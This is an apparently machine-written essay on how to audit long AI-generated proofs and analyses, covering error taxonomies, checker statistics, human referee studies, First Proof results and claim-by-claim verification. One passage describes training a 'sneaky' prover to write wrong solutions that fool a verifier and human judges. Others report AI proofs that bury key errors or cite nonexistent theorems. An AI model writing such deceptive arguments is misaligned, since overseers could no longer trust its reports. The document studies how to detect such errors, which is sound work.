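# Finding the Errors in Long Machine-Written Arguments

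## What an audit of a long argument has to find

Auditing an argument means searching it for the places where it fails. AI systems now write mathematical proofs, and analyses in other fields, that run to hundreds of steps. A few of those steps are wrong, and the overseer (whoever has to decide whether to rely on the conclusion) can seldom redo the work. Much of the evidence on how well audits work comes from mathematics, because mathematicians can usually settle whether a step is wrong. In a well-documented mathematical case from October 2026, one small error invalidated three papers.

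### The sign error in OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company blamed a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used.

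All three papers relate to the Hodge conjecture, which roughly asks which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart on the portal 网易 (NetEase), gives the fullest account of the error, drawing on OpenAI's withdrawal notices. The first paper gives a geometric operation the sign +1. By the paper's own convention, the sign should be -1. The sign feeds into a count whose terms were supposed to cancel to zero, but they don't. The paper relies on a classical theorem that applies only when that count is zero. Without the theorem, the paper's construction is unsupported, and the other two papers use the same construction.

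OpenAI said in all three notices that withdrawing the proofs did not mean the statements were false. A failed proof leaves a statement as open as it was before. People also make fatal mistakes in this area of geometry. In *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, Terasoma (2002) claimed a result on a closely related question, then withdrew it ten days later with the words "Please forget our result!!" because the proof contained a fatal mistake.

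The faulty manuscript was dated 18 September, almost three weeks before the public saw it, and it stood for about a day afterwards. OpenAI has not said who found the error, or how. The case is therefore poor evidence about which method of checking works, but it is more useful as an illustration of what any method has to find.

### Steps and what rests on them

A *step* is one unit of reasoning that draws a conclusion from premises or from earlier steps. A *premise* is something the argument takes as given: a definition, a known theorem, a measured figure. Both contain *claims*, statements that someone can judge true or false apart from the reasoning around them. Compressed to a few lines, the withdrawn argument runs roughly like this:

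1. A convention fixes the sign of the operation (premise).
2. Under that convention, the sign is +1.
3. With that sign, the count is zero.
4. A classical theorem covers every case in which the count is zero (premise).
5. So the theorem applies here, and the construction goes through.
6. So the result about eight-dimensional shapes that the paper set out to prove holds.

The lines are numbered in reading order, which is not quite the order in which they depend on each other. Line 4 doesn't depend on line 3, for example, while line 5 depends on both. A *dependency graph* shows these dependencies by drawing each step as a point, with an arrow to every step that depends on it. An auditor who finds a bad step can follow the arrows forward to see what has lost its support. Here the arrows lead from the sign to the count, then to the theorem's application and the construction, and from there to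 two other papers.

The graph is just as useful for showing which results survive. OpenAI had grouped the three withdrawn papers with a fourth, a proof of the rational Hodge conjecture for a large class of shapes called CM abelian varieties. That paper was not withdrawn, and 网易 reports that its new version changed only the citations, so it evidently did not rest on the faulty construction. Someone who knew only that "the Hodge papers have an error" could not have told it from the withdrawn ones.

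Dependencies between documents are easy to overlook, and a release of this size has many. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the example of the release's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either when they wrote on 10 October. A reader who checks all 62 pages and finds no errors has confirmed only that the proof holds if the other two papers do. The article also notes that four papers in the release cite its 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. But a paper can cite a result without depending on it, and a list of references doesn't show whether it does.

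Some people already use such graphs to organise their work on proofs. *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes an effort in which several AI agents worked on ten research-level problems, with diagrams of how the claims depended on one another used to locate gaps and direct revisions. Corneli also keeps a problem's mathematical status separate from its status in quality control. That seems right, since a step in which nobody has found a fault may simply not have been checked.

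A *load-bearing step* is one whose failure leaves the final conclusion without support. The sign was load-bearing. Another manuscript from the same release, on a conjecture of the geometer Simon Donaldson, contained an error that was not. According to 网易, the main result stands, but the paper also made a stronger side claim that was too broad. OpenAI's revision narrows that claim to a particular case and adds an example showing that the original claim is false in general.

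Whether a step is load-bearing depends on which conclusion the overseer cares about. The overreach was harmless for someone building on Donaldson's conjecture, but it would have been a problem for anyone planning to use the side claim. It also depends on the rest of the argument. If a paper proves a lemma in two independent ways, neither proof is load-bearing alone, though the lemma may be.

Outside mathematics, it is less clear which errors are load-bearing. A forecast or policy analysis often rests on several partial reasons, and losing one weakens the conclusion without removing all its support. An auditor can still ask how much the conclusion would change if a given step failed, but the answer is a matter of degree, and two competent people may disagree about it. Measurements of how well a method finds load-bearing errors in mathematics may not apply to these arguments.

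### Kinds of fault

Four things can be wrong with a step, and they call for different responses.

A long argument may start from a false premise. In the withdrawn paper, the value +1 was false, and everything after it took that value as given. In an economic analysis, the false premise might be a growth rate copied from the wrong row of a table. The later reasoning can be valid, so nothing in it need look odd. Catching a false premise generally means checking its source, which for the withdrawn paper was its own statement of its convention.

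An invalid inference is a different failure, in which the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. The paper would have made one if it had recorded the sign correctly, found a count other than zero and applied the theorem anyway. Deducing a rule for all cases from a proof that covers only some of them is also an invalid inference. In principle, a reader who knows the subject can spot this kind of error from the text alone.

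A missing justification is harder to classify. The conclusion may be true, and may even follow from the earlier steps, but the text does not give the reader enough to tell. How much is enough depends on the reader. A specialist can fill in "by a standard argument" where a graduate student gets stuck and a cautious referee asks for more detail. This affects any test of a checking method, because someone has to decide which steps count as errors. If one group of graders counts gaps as errors and another does not, the same checker will have different miss rates against the two sets of labels.

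Finally, some errors are harmless slips, such as a typo, an outdated reference, or a wrong index that is corrected without comment in the next line. Fixing them doesn't change anything in the argument that a reader would want to use.

How an error looks is a poor guide to whether it is fatal or harmless. The flipped sign was fatal here because of its position in the dependency graph, though a flipped sign is the standard example of a harmless slip and in many papers is one. A page of confused reasoning in a remark that nothing depends on does less damage.

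OpenAI's corrections covered most of this range. Besides withdrawing three papers, it revised 14 manuscripts in that first round, fixing proofs, correcting statements, and clarifying assumptions and dependencies; one revision only removed an outdated citation. In 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, a company spokesperson says OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't repair it. Leech and colleagues say repairs on this scale are normal in frontier mathematics.

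Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts is about 2.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because it counts only what OpenAI had acted on within a day or so and mixes fatal errors with at least one trivial fix. OpenAI itself expected more errors. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reported the company's warning that some of the results without a computer-checked version could have issues, and about 42% of the manuscripts had such a version of their main result. The results also take longer to check than to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average result at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and a specialist could spend that long checking a few pages.

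### Why steps after the first error are hard to label

The *first error* is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the steps before it. In the withdrawn argument, it is line 2, the step about the sign. An auditor also has to decide what to say about line 3, the claim that the count is zero.

Both answers are defensible. Line 3 is false, but it follows from line 2, so an author who believed line 2 had good reason to write it. The lines after it are also sound reasoning from a bad starting point. If the auditor marks all of them wrong, one mistake turns into dozens, and a checker that missed the sign error but objected to the conclusion appears to have done well. If the auditor marks all of them right, the record shows a proof with one bad line and a good ending, which doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the ending.

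Researchers who build labelled collections of flawed reasoning have had to choose. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. They then observe that later steps inherit the error, which leaves the correctness of each one ill-defined. Their way out is to stop labelling single steps and label *prefixes*, meaning the argument from its beginning up to some point. Write $y_t = 1$ if the first $t$ steps contain an error and $y_t = 0$ if they do not. Extending a flawed prefix cannot repair it, so

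$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t.$$

The labels of a flawed argument therefore look like 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the first 1 marks the first error. This assumes that the author never goes back to correct an earlier step; Jia and colleagues treat reasoning with backtracking separately. Under this assumption, an audit can look for the single step where the argument first goes wrong instead of identifying every wrong step.

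Prefix labels are tidy, but they don't record a second, unrelated error further down, so an author who repairs the first error has to start the audit again. They also count every step equally, so a single error makes the whole argument flawed. By that rule the manuscript on Donaldson's conjecture is flawed, even though its main theorem survived. That may be fine for training a model to notice mistakes, but an overseer who wants to know whether to believe the theorem also needs the dependency graph.

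The graph also narrows the original problem, because only the steps that depend on the first error, directly or through other steps, are ambiguous. The rest have a clear status wherever they appear on the page. For each ambiguous step, an auditor can record whether the claim is true and whether it would follow if everything before it were true. The second question is often easier to answer because it requires only the text in front of the reader. But every line after the sign error in the withdrawn argument passes this second test, so the test gives a checker that misses the error no later chance to catch it.

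### Measuring a checker

*Localization* means naming the step where an argument fails, as opposed to judging the whole argument bad. The verdict alone can be enough for someone who only wants to reject weak work, but anyone who wants to repair the argument, or find out what else fails because of that step, needs the location. Giving the location also makes a checker's complaint quicker to confirm. A specialist can test "the sign of this operation should be -1 by your own convention" in a few minutes, while testing "this proof seems wrong" could take a week.

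A check's *miss rate* is the share of real errors that it passes as sound, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of sound material that it flags as wrong. The meaning of both rates depends on the unit being checked.

| | Counting steps | Counting whole arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of bad steps that the check passes | Share of flawed arguments that the check passes as sound |
| False alarm rate | Share of sound steps that the check flags | Share of sound arguments that the check flags as flawed |

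A figure such as "10% misses" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which column it belongs to. Step-level rates also depend on the size of a step. If one team divides a proof into 40 paragraphs and another into 400 sentences, their rates measure different things.

### What small error rates do over 200 steps

The numbers in this part are made up, chosen to be easy to work with. Take an argument of 200 steps and suppose that each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. That sounds like careful work. The chance that all 200 steps are right is $0.99^{200}$, about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is

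$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

About 87% of such arguments contain an error. About 60% contain two or more, and labels that stop at the first error miss the rest. For nine in ten arguments to be free of errors, the author could make a mistake on at most about one step in 1,900.

The calculation assumes that every error matters and that errors are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. If the conclusion depends on only 50 of the 200 steps, the chance that at least one of those is wrong is about 40%, so many arguments that contain errors still support their conclusions. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that has misread a convention will probably misapply it more than once. Suppose one argument in five has errors in 5% of its steps and the other four have none. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 20% of arguments contain an error.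 Estimating how many arguments to distrust therefore requires some idea of how errors cluster, as well as the per-step error rate.

Now put a checker to work on a 200-step argument with exactly one bad step. The checker catches bad steps 90% of the time, a step-level miss rate of 10%, and it flags 2% of sound steps. On average, per argument, it produces

- $1 \times 0.90 = 0.90$ correct flags, and
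- $199 \times 0.02 = 3.98$ false ones.

That makes 4.88 flags, and $0.90 / 4.88 \approx 0.18$, so over many such arguments the overseer should expect only about 18% of the flags to be right. This happens even with a reasonably good checker, because sound steps outnumber the bad step by 199 to 1 and a low rate of false alarms across them produces more false flags than correct ones.

Whether 18% is good enough depends on how the overseer uses the flags. They are quite valuable as a reading list, because the overseer has about five steps to examine instead of 200, with a 90% chance that the bad one is among them. But if the overseer sends them straight back to the author as corrections to make, four out of five will be attempts to fix a correct step. Raising the catch rate barely increases the share of flags that are right. A checker that caught every bad step, with the same false alarm rate,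 would bring it to about 20%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it from 18% to about 69%.

The same checker does far worse at judging whole arguments if a single flag means rejection. If we again assume that its mistakes are independent, a flawed argument passes only about 0.2% of the time, because the checker must miss the bad step and raise no false alarm on the other 199. This low miss rate is misleading if reported alone, because a completely sound argument of 200 steps draws at least one flag with probability $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. The checker rejects nearly every argument, sound or flawed, and many of its correct rejections rest partly or wholly on flags on sound steps. To pass nine in ten sound arguments of this length, it could flag no more than about one sound step in 1,900.

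## How well people find errors by reading

The imaginary checker in the last calculation caught nine in ten bad steps. People reading in the ordinary way did much worse in the experiments that come closest to measuring this, though those experiments used medical papers. A further problem with proofs is that mathematicians don't always agree on what counts as an error.

### Errors planted in medical papers

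The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant errors in a text and count how many of them readers report. Researchers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, have done this at least twice. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted, then sent it to reviewers on the journal's list. The 221 people who reviewed it mentioned an average of about two of the eight.

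Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger version with three reports of randomised trials, each altered to contain nine major errors and five minor ones. The journal asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic peer review. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, so they missed roughly 70% of them. Individual reviewers varied a lot. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that across several experiments of this kind, no reviewer found every planted error and some found none.

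The 70% miss rate probably overstates how often a bad paper gets through. A reviewer who has found two fatal faults can recommend rejection without looking for more, so the share of bad papers that reviewers miss may be a good deal lower. But if a long argument has only one bad step, a reader with a 30% chance of catching that step will miss the error 70% of the time.

Reviewers seem to miss real flaws as well as planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers picked up only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of training with 616 reviewers and found that it had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise and results varied between trials. In the one trial that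 recorded time, reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript with or without training.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to proofs. Many faults in a trial report are omissions, such as a missing account of how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what the report should contain, whereas an invalid step in a proof is written on the page. The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms, because nobody can be sure that the original papers were free of other errors.

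### Mathematicians reading short proofs

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged short purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, and Inglis and Alcock took this as a sign that they were working out the unstated reason that leads from one line to the next. A reader has to do this at every line to check an argument's inferences.

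Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid. In a follow-up, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after being shown a reason others had given for rejecting it.

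So the disagreement was mostly about whether the alleged gap mattered. People who accepted the proof could see the gap and still thought the argument good enough. The same problem with missing justifications therefore arises even in an undergraduate exercise, where one would expect it least.

Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians validate proofs and then interviewed them. They used formal reasoning, informal deduction and examples, and how they read depended on whether they thought the author was a student or a mathematician. It is unclear which of these a language model should count as.

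### The second round of First Proof

The best public record of experts reading machine-written research mathematics comes from First Proof, a project where mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. Its first round, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted ten problems, gave anyone a week to answer, and did not grade the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the round had shown how difficult it can be to check the results (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

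The second round was a proper benchmark, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians in a range of fields contributed problems from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. One outside expert refereed each human proof. The contributors then tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, under an arrangement that kept the companies from retaining the text. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because the answers followed quickly from existing literature. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

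Four systems then had 24 hours to attempt all ten with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams built the other three, which were *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times and check their output. One system lost an answer to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

Thirty specialists, three per problem, refereed the solutions. They did not know which system had written each solution, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors turned their reports into one verdict. The totals for these verdicts are as follows.

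| Verdict | What it meant | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors that are easy to correct, or sound mathematics with poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody could clearly salvage | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two grades. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers told them to count a revision as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem so completely that nobody needed to review the correction. This test replaces the vague question of how much justification is enough with one that a specialist can answer, although two specialists can still answer it differently.

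The refereeing centred on a two-day meeting at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, and grading finished on 8 June. Each of the 39 solutions received two or three reports, and each referee handled three or four solutions on average, all to the same problem. That is about half a working day per solution, or a little more for referees who continued after the meeting. At two referees and half a day each, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October would take 722 days of specialists' time, and many are far longer than 12 pages.

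### What the referees objected to

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions repeatedly treated routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. One solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) was clear until the crucial step, where a vague paragraph relied on standard arguments that were not sufficient. An auditor short of time might start by looking for the place where a long text suddenly becomes brief.

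False citations were another common fault, and some proofs depended entirely on them. In one answer to a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove. That paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. The error was a false premise. The reasoning after it was valid and trivial, so a reader could catch the error only by knowing the paper or looking it up.

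Other errors took more specialised knowledge to find. A solution to a problem about random processes cited a real result but overstated it, claiming that a property held everywhere when the result gives it only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. The problem was difficult because of those exceptions. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. A flawed solution in metric geometry was much easier to catch, since its first page contained two false inequalities. Enlarging the shapes by a factor $c$ multiplies one side of each inequality by $c^4$ and the other by $c^5$, so neither can hold at every size.

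The referees could not always tell whether a doubtful step was false. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, based its matroid proof on a "fact" that it wrongly said was in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on this claim, came to think it was probably true, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

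These referees had advantages that an overseer usually lacks. They were specialists in the problem, the texts were short, and their reports compare the machine's arguments with the human solution, so they knew what a correct answer looked like. Nobody had planted errors in the texts, so the exercise gives no miss rate. An error that every referee overlooked would not appear in the reports. The reports are still useful as labels, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested automated reviewers against those on which the referees agreed.

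The systems have since improved. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round, in which 30 reviewers met for two days to grade five systems on ten new problems. The round introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so a system scored higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad proof. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. Two other harnesses got four and three, and a system built on a freely downloadable model got none, by the count in the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The survey also warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

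Better systems change a reader's work but don't necessarily make it easier. A referee expects errors and looks for them when half the solutions are bad. If nine in ten are right, the bad one is harder to pick out, and a larger share of any reader's objections will be mistaken.

### An objection to a formula that was not there

Human readers raise false alarms too. A well-documented one came from the review of an earlier OpenAI release, a set of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science published on 1 August 2026. One result concerns quantum parallel repetition, the question of how the chance of winning a game changes when players who share quantum states play many copies of it at once. An early audit reported that a condition in the proof was reversed, but the auditors later withdrew the objection.

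Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, trace the objection to a bar that was lost when software extracted the manuscript's text from the PDF. The condition in the manuscript is about the probability $\mathbb{P}(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D)$, where $W_D$ is the event that the players win every copy of the game in some set $D$, $W_i$ is the event that they win copy $i$, and $\overline{W_i}$ is the event that they lose it. It says that, once the players have won the copies in $D$, their chance of losing another copy, averaged over all the others, is more than a threshold $\delta$. Without the bar, the condition is about winning. The objection was a reasonable criticism of that altered formula, and could even support a counterexample to it, but it did not apply to OpenAI's proof.

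In October a wrong sign invalidated three papers, and here a missing bar suggested an error that did not exist. Anyone about to report an error that depends on a sign, a bar or an index should first check the typeset page, which takes about a minute.

The two authors took part in the audit that made the mistake, so their account of the wider review is not independent. It covers 18 assessments of the ten chapters, in which no confirmed error in a main result remains. The assessments vary considerably in depth. One reviewer recomputed a central constant in the first chapter but did not rederive every estimate that leads to it. Two reviewers of the eighth chapter found no definite error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that chapter as "verification incomplete", which they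 distinguish from both a confirmed error and an unresolved gap. More reviews could use this category, since an overseer who hears only that a proof passed can't tell which parts anyone checked.

### Whether good writing still means anything

Mathematicians rarely check every line of a paper. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a "smell" that experienced readers use to judge an argument before examining its steps. An argument smells good if it explains why the result is true, separates the hard parts from the routine ones, and has a strategy that would probably still work despite a local mistake. Papers in some fields now exceed a hundred pages, and referees rely on this sense more than they used to.

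Machine-written text may read like good mathematics whether or not it is correct. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, but that "AI has broken that signal." In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he describes errors that are subtle to find and, once found, stupid in a way no human's would be. After First Proof's first round, the mathematician Daniel Litt complained to Scientific American that models overstate the results they cite or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

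This evidence is testimony from people who read many proofs, and no one has measured how many more errors readers miss without the cue. The First Proof reports offer some support. They suggest that a reader who judged proofs by the clarity of their prose would have accepted flawed proofs and rejected correct ones. The matroid solution with the missing step was lucid. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered a topology problem correctly, but the referees agreed that its prose was too poor for publication. One referee found the same harness's flawless proof in lattice theory "quite difficult to check line-by-line". The October round scored exposition separately from correctness, and First Proof reported that ProofCouncil, with nine correct answers out of ten, received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its responses.

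Some cues still help readers find errors, such as the uneven detail that the referees remarked on, or an unsupported appeal to "standard arguments" at the hardest point. Several weak solutions even included an admission that they were partial. But companies can train a model not to leave such traces, and a cue that works on the systems of 2026 may not work on later ones.

### Training models to write text that readers can check

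Alternatively, models can be trained to produce reasoning that is easier to verify. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), and found that training a model only to reach correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow.

Their remedy was a game between models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A stronger model, the prover, wrote solutions in either a helpful role, which rewarded correct solutions that the verifier accepted, or a sneaky role, which rewarded incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the results and repeated the process, so the verifier was trained on increasingly persuasive mistakes.

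They also gave the solutions to people who had limited time to judge them. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. Training a model to write for a weak checker therefore seems to help human readers too, and training it to deceive that checker seems to make it better at deceiving people. Whether the method helps an overseer depends on which kind of text a deployed model produces, and a reader can't tell from the text whether the model is being helpful or sneaky.

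Kirchner and colleagues describe a tension between performance and legibility, which gives a company that competes on correct answers a reason not to train for legibility. The experiment was also very different from checking the arguments that most need it. Its solutions were a few lines long, and the judges had to say whether a solution was correct, not where it failed. The main limitation is that the training needs problems with known answers, because there is no other way to tell a helpful solution from a sneaky one. Such answers are available for grade-school problems but not for new theorems or policy analyses. The researchers identified training with few or no known answers as future work.

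## Splitting a text into claims and checking each one

An overseer can also split a long text into short claims and check them one at a time, with models doing most of the splitting and checking. Researchers call this *decompose-then-verify*, and it is now the usual way to fact-check long answers from language models. It is good for finding false premises, since a checker can look up the source for a date or a cited theorem. It is much less useful for finding invalid inferences, because a list of claims leaves out the inferences that connect them.

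### From sentences to verdicts

Most versions go through the same five stages, which Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe in detail:

1. Extract the claims. A model goes through the text sentence by sentence and writes out every statement that someone could check.
2. Make each claim readable on its own. "It doubled its output within five years" might become "The Harwick plant doubled its output between 1998 and 2003" (an invented example).
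3. Retrieve evidence, usually by searching Wikipedia, the web or a set of supplied documents.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into one for the whole text.

How finely to split a text is partly a matter of taste. Across six test settings, Magomere and colleagues got about 23 claims per item with the prompt from FActScore, an early system, about 8 with their own trained splitter, and fewer than 2 with DyDecomp, which learns when a claim needs splitting. So a result like "95% of the claims were supported" depends on the splitter as well as the text.

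Models extract claims accurately from encyclopedic writing. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers into claims. Two of the authors checked 410 of the extracted claims, from 15 answers, by hand. One claim misstated the answer it came from, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had left out three claims. The sample was small, though, and the prompts asked for biographies or for facts about things like mountains and chemical elements, not for arguments.

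Arguments make the second stage harder. The usual proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational begins by supposing that $\sqrt{2} = a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers with no common factor, and deduces that $a$ is even. Taken alone, "$\sqrt{2} = a/b$" is false, and a checker that marked it as an error would be wrong about the proof. The extractor has to include in each claim every supposition that the claim relies on, as in "if $\sqrt{2} = a/b$ in lowest terms, then $a$ is even". A long proof may have several suppositions in force at once.

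Retrieval is little help with new results, because no reference work can confirm a lemma that a model has just proved. The third stage is therefore mostly useful for checking what a text takes from other sources. Some serious errors are of this kind, such as the false citations that referees found in First Proof's second round.

When there is no source to consult, a checker can ask the model the same question several more times and see whether the other answers support the claim. Bouchard and colleagues found that the best scores based on this method ranked a true claim above a false one between 67% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and the subject (guessing would give 50%). Five extra answers were usually enough, so each text needs about six additional model calls, including one to split it into claims. Another version turns every claim into a question and asks the model that question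 repeatedly. It performed worse and, by the paper's formula, needs about 176 calls for an answer with 25 claims. Neither version can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Factual precision

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to report the share of claims that passed:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of all claims}}.$$

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this measure popular. The team asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into claims, starting from a model's draft list, and other freelancers checked the claims against Wikipedia. A typical biography had 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 claims. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. Human checking cost about $4 a biography, or roughly 10 to 15 cents a claim, so the team also built an automatic version whose scores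 came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. This doesn't mean that the automatic version judged 98% of claims correctly, because the scores are averages for a whole system, and wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, does the same job with a language model and web search, so it isn't limited to topics that have a Wikipedia article. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the original formula and its assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally.

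Giving every claim equal weight is a reasonable simplification for a biography, but it doesn't work for an argument. Suppose a report recommends that a city build a reservoir, and makes 100 claims. Ninety-nine are correct, including those about the city's history, its population and the price of pumps. The remaining claim gives the yearly fall in the water table, and a misplaced decimal point has made the figure ten times too large. The report's factual precision is 99%, the same as if its only mistake were the year the mayor took office, even though this mistake invalidates the case for the reservoir.

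A stricter rule is to flag the whole text if any claim fails. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a system that compares each claim with passages of the source at five sizes, from the whole document down to sixteenths of it. For each claim, it subtracts the strongest contradiction it finds from the strongest support, and it flags the text if the result is zero or less for any claim. This requires one call to a generative model to extract the claims, plus at most 31 passes of a much smaller model per claim. A text with 200 claims would need up to 6,200 of those passes, but the small model runs on a consumer graphics card.

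The strict rule would flag the reservoir report, but it would flag it just as readily for the mayor's date, because it treats every claim as essential to the conclusion. It also produces more false alarms as a text gets longer, as in the earlier 200-step example.

Bouchard and colleagues found that a text's lowest claim score predicted its factual precision less well than the average of its claim scores, with correlations 0.10 to 0.17 lower on average. This is weak evidence for averaging, because factual precision is itself an average, so one would expect an average to predict it best. The comparison doesn't show which rule is better at picking out texts with a fatal error, and Bouchard and colleagues accept that the lowest score may be preferable where the stakes are high.

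### True claims and a conclusion that does not follow

Weighting the claims by importance would fix the reservoir example. It would do nothing for this one:

1. Every prime number greater than 2 is odd.
2. 97 is greater than 2.
3. 97 is odd.
4. So 97 is prime.

All four claims are true, so the factual precision is 100% under any weighting. Line 4 still doesn't follow from the others. If we replace 97 with 99, the first three lines stay true and the last becomes false, since $99 = 9 \times 11$. Whoever wrote the argument treated "every prime greater than 2 is odd" as if it meant "every odd number greater than 2 is prime".

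One could add the inference to the list as a fifth claim, but the wording matters. "If 97 is odd and greater than 2, then 97 is prime" counts as true in standard logic because 97 is prime. The claim to add is the general rule the step relies on, "every odd number greater than 2 is prime", which a checker can reject at once. Claim extractors don't normally list such rules, because they don't appear in the text. Argument maps are meant to make them explicit by recording the premises each inference needs.

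In a real audit, nobody knows yet whether the conclusion is true. A checker that searches for evidence of a new theorem or forecast will find none and return "not supported", whether the reasoning is good or bad. Claim-by-claim checking is therefore not useful for new conclusions, and it can also pass a bad inference when the conclusion is already well known.

### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

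Splitting even plain factual claims into parts doesn't reliably lead to better judgments. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 rumours from Twitter that each made several assertions about a breaking news event. A model split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students labelled the sub-claims true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified each label. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each rumour was true or false, using different material in different tests. The study scored these judgments by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances misses against false alarms, and gives true and false rumours equal weight.

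| What the model saw | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

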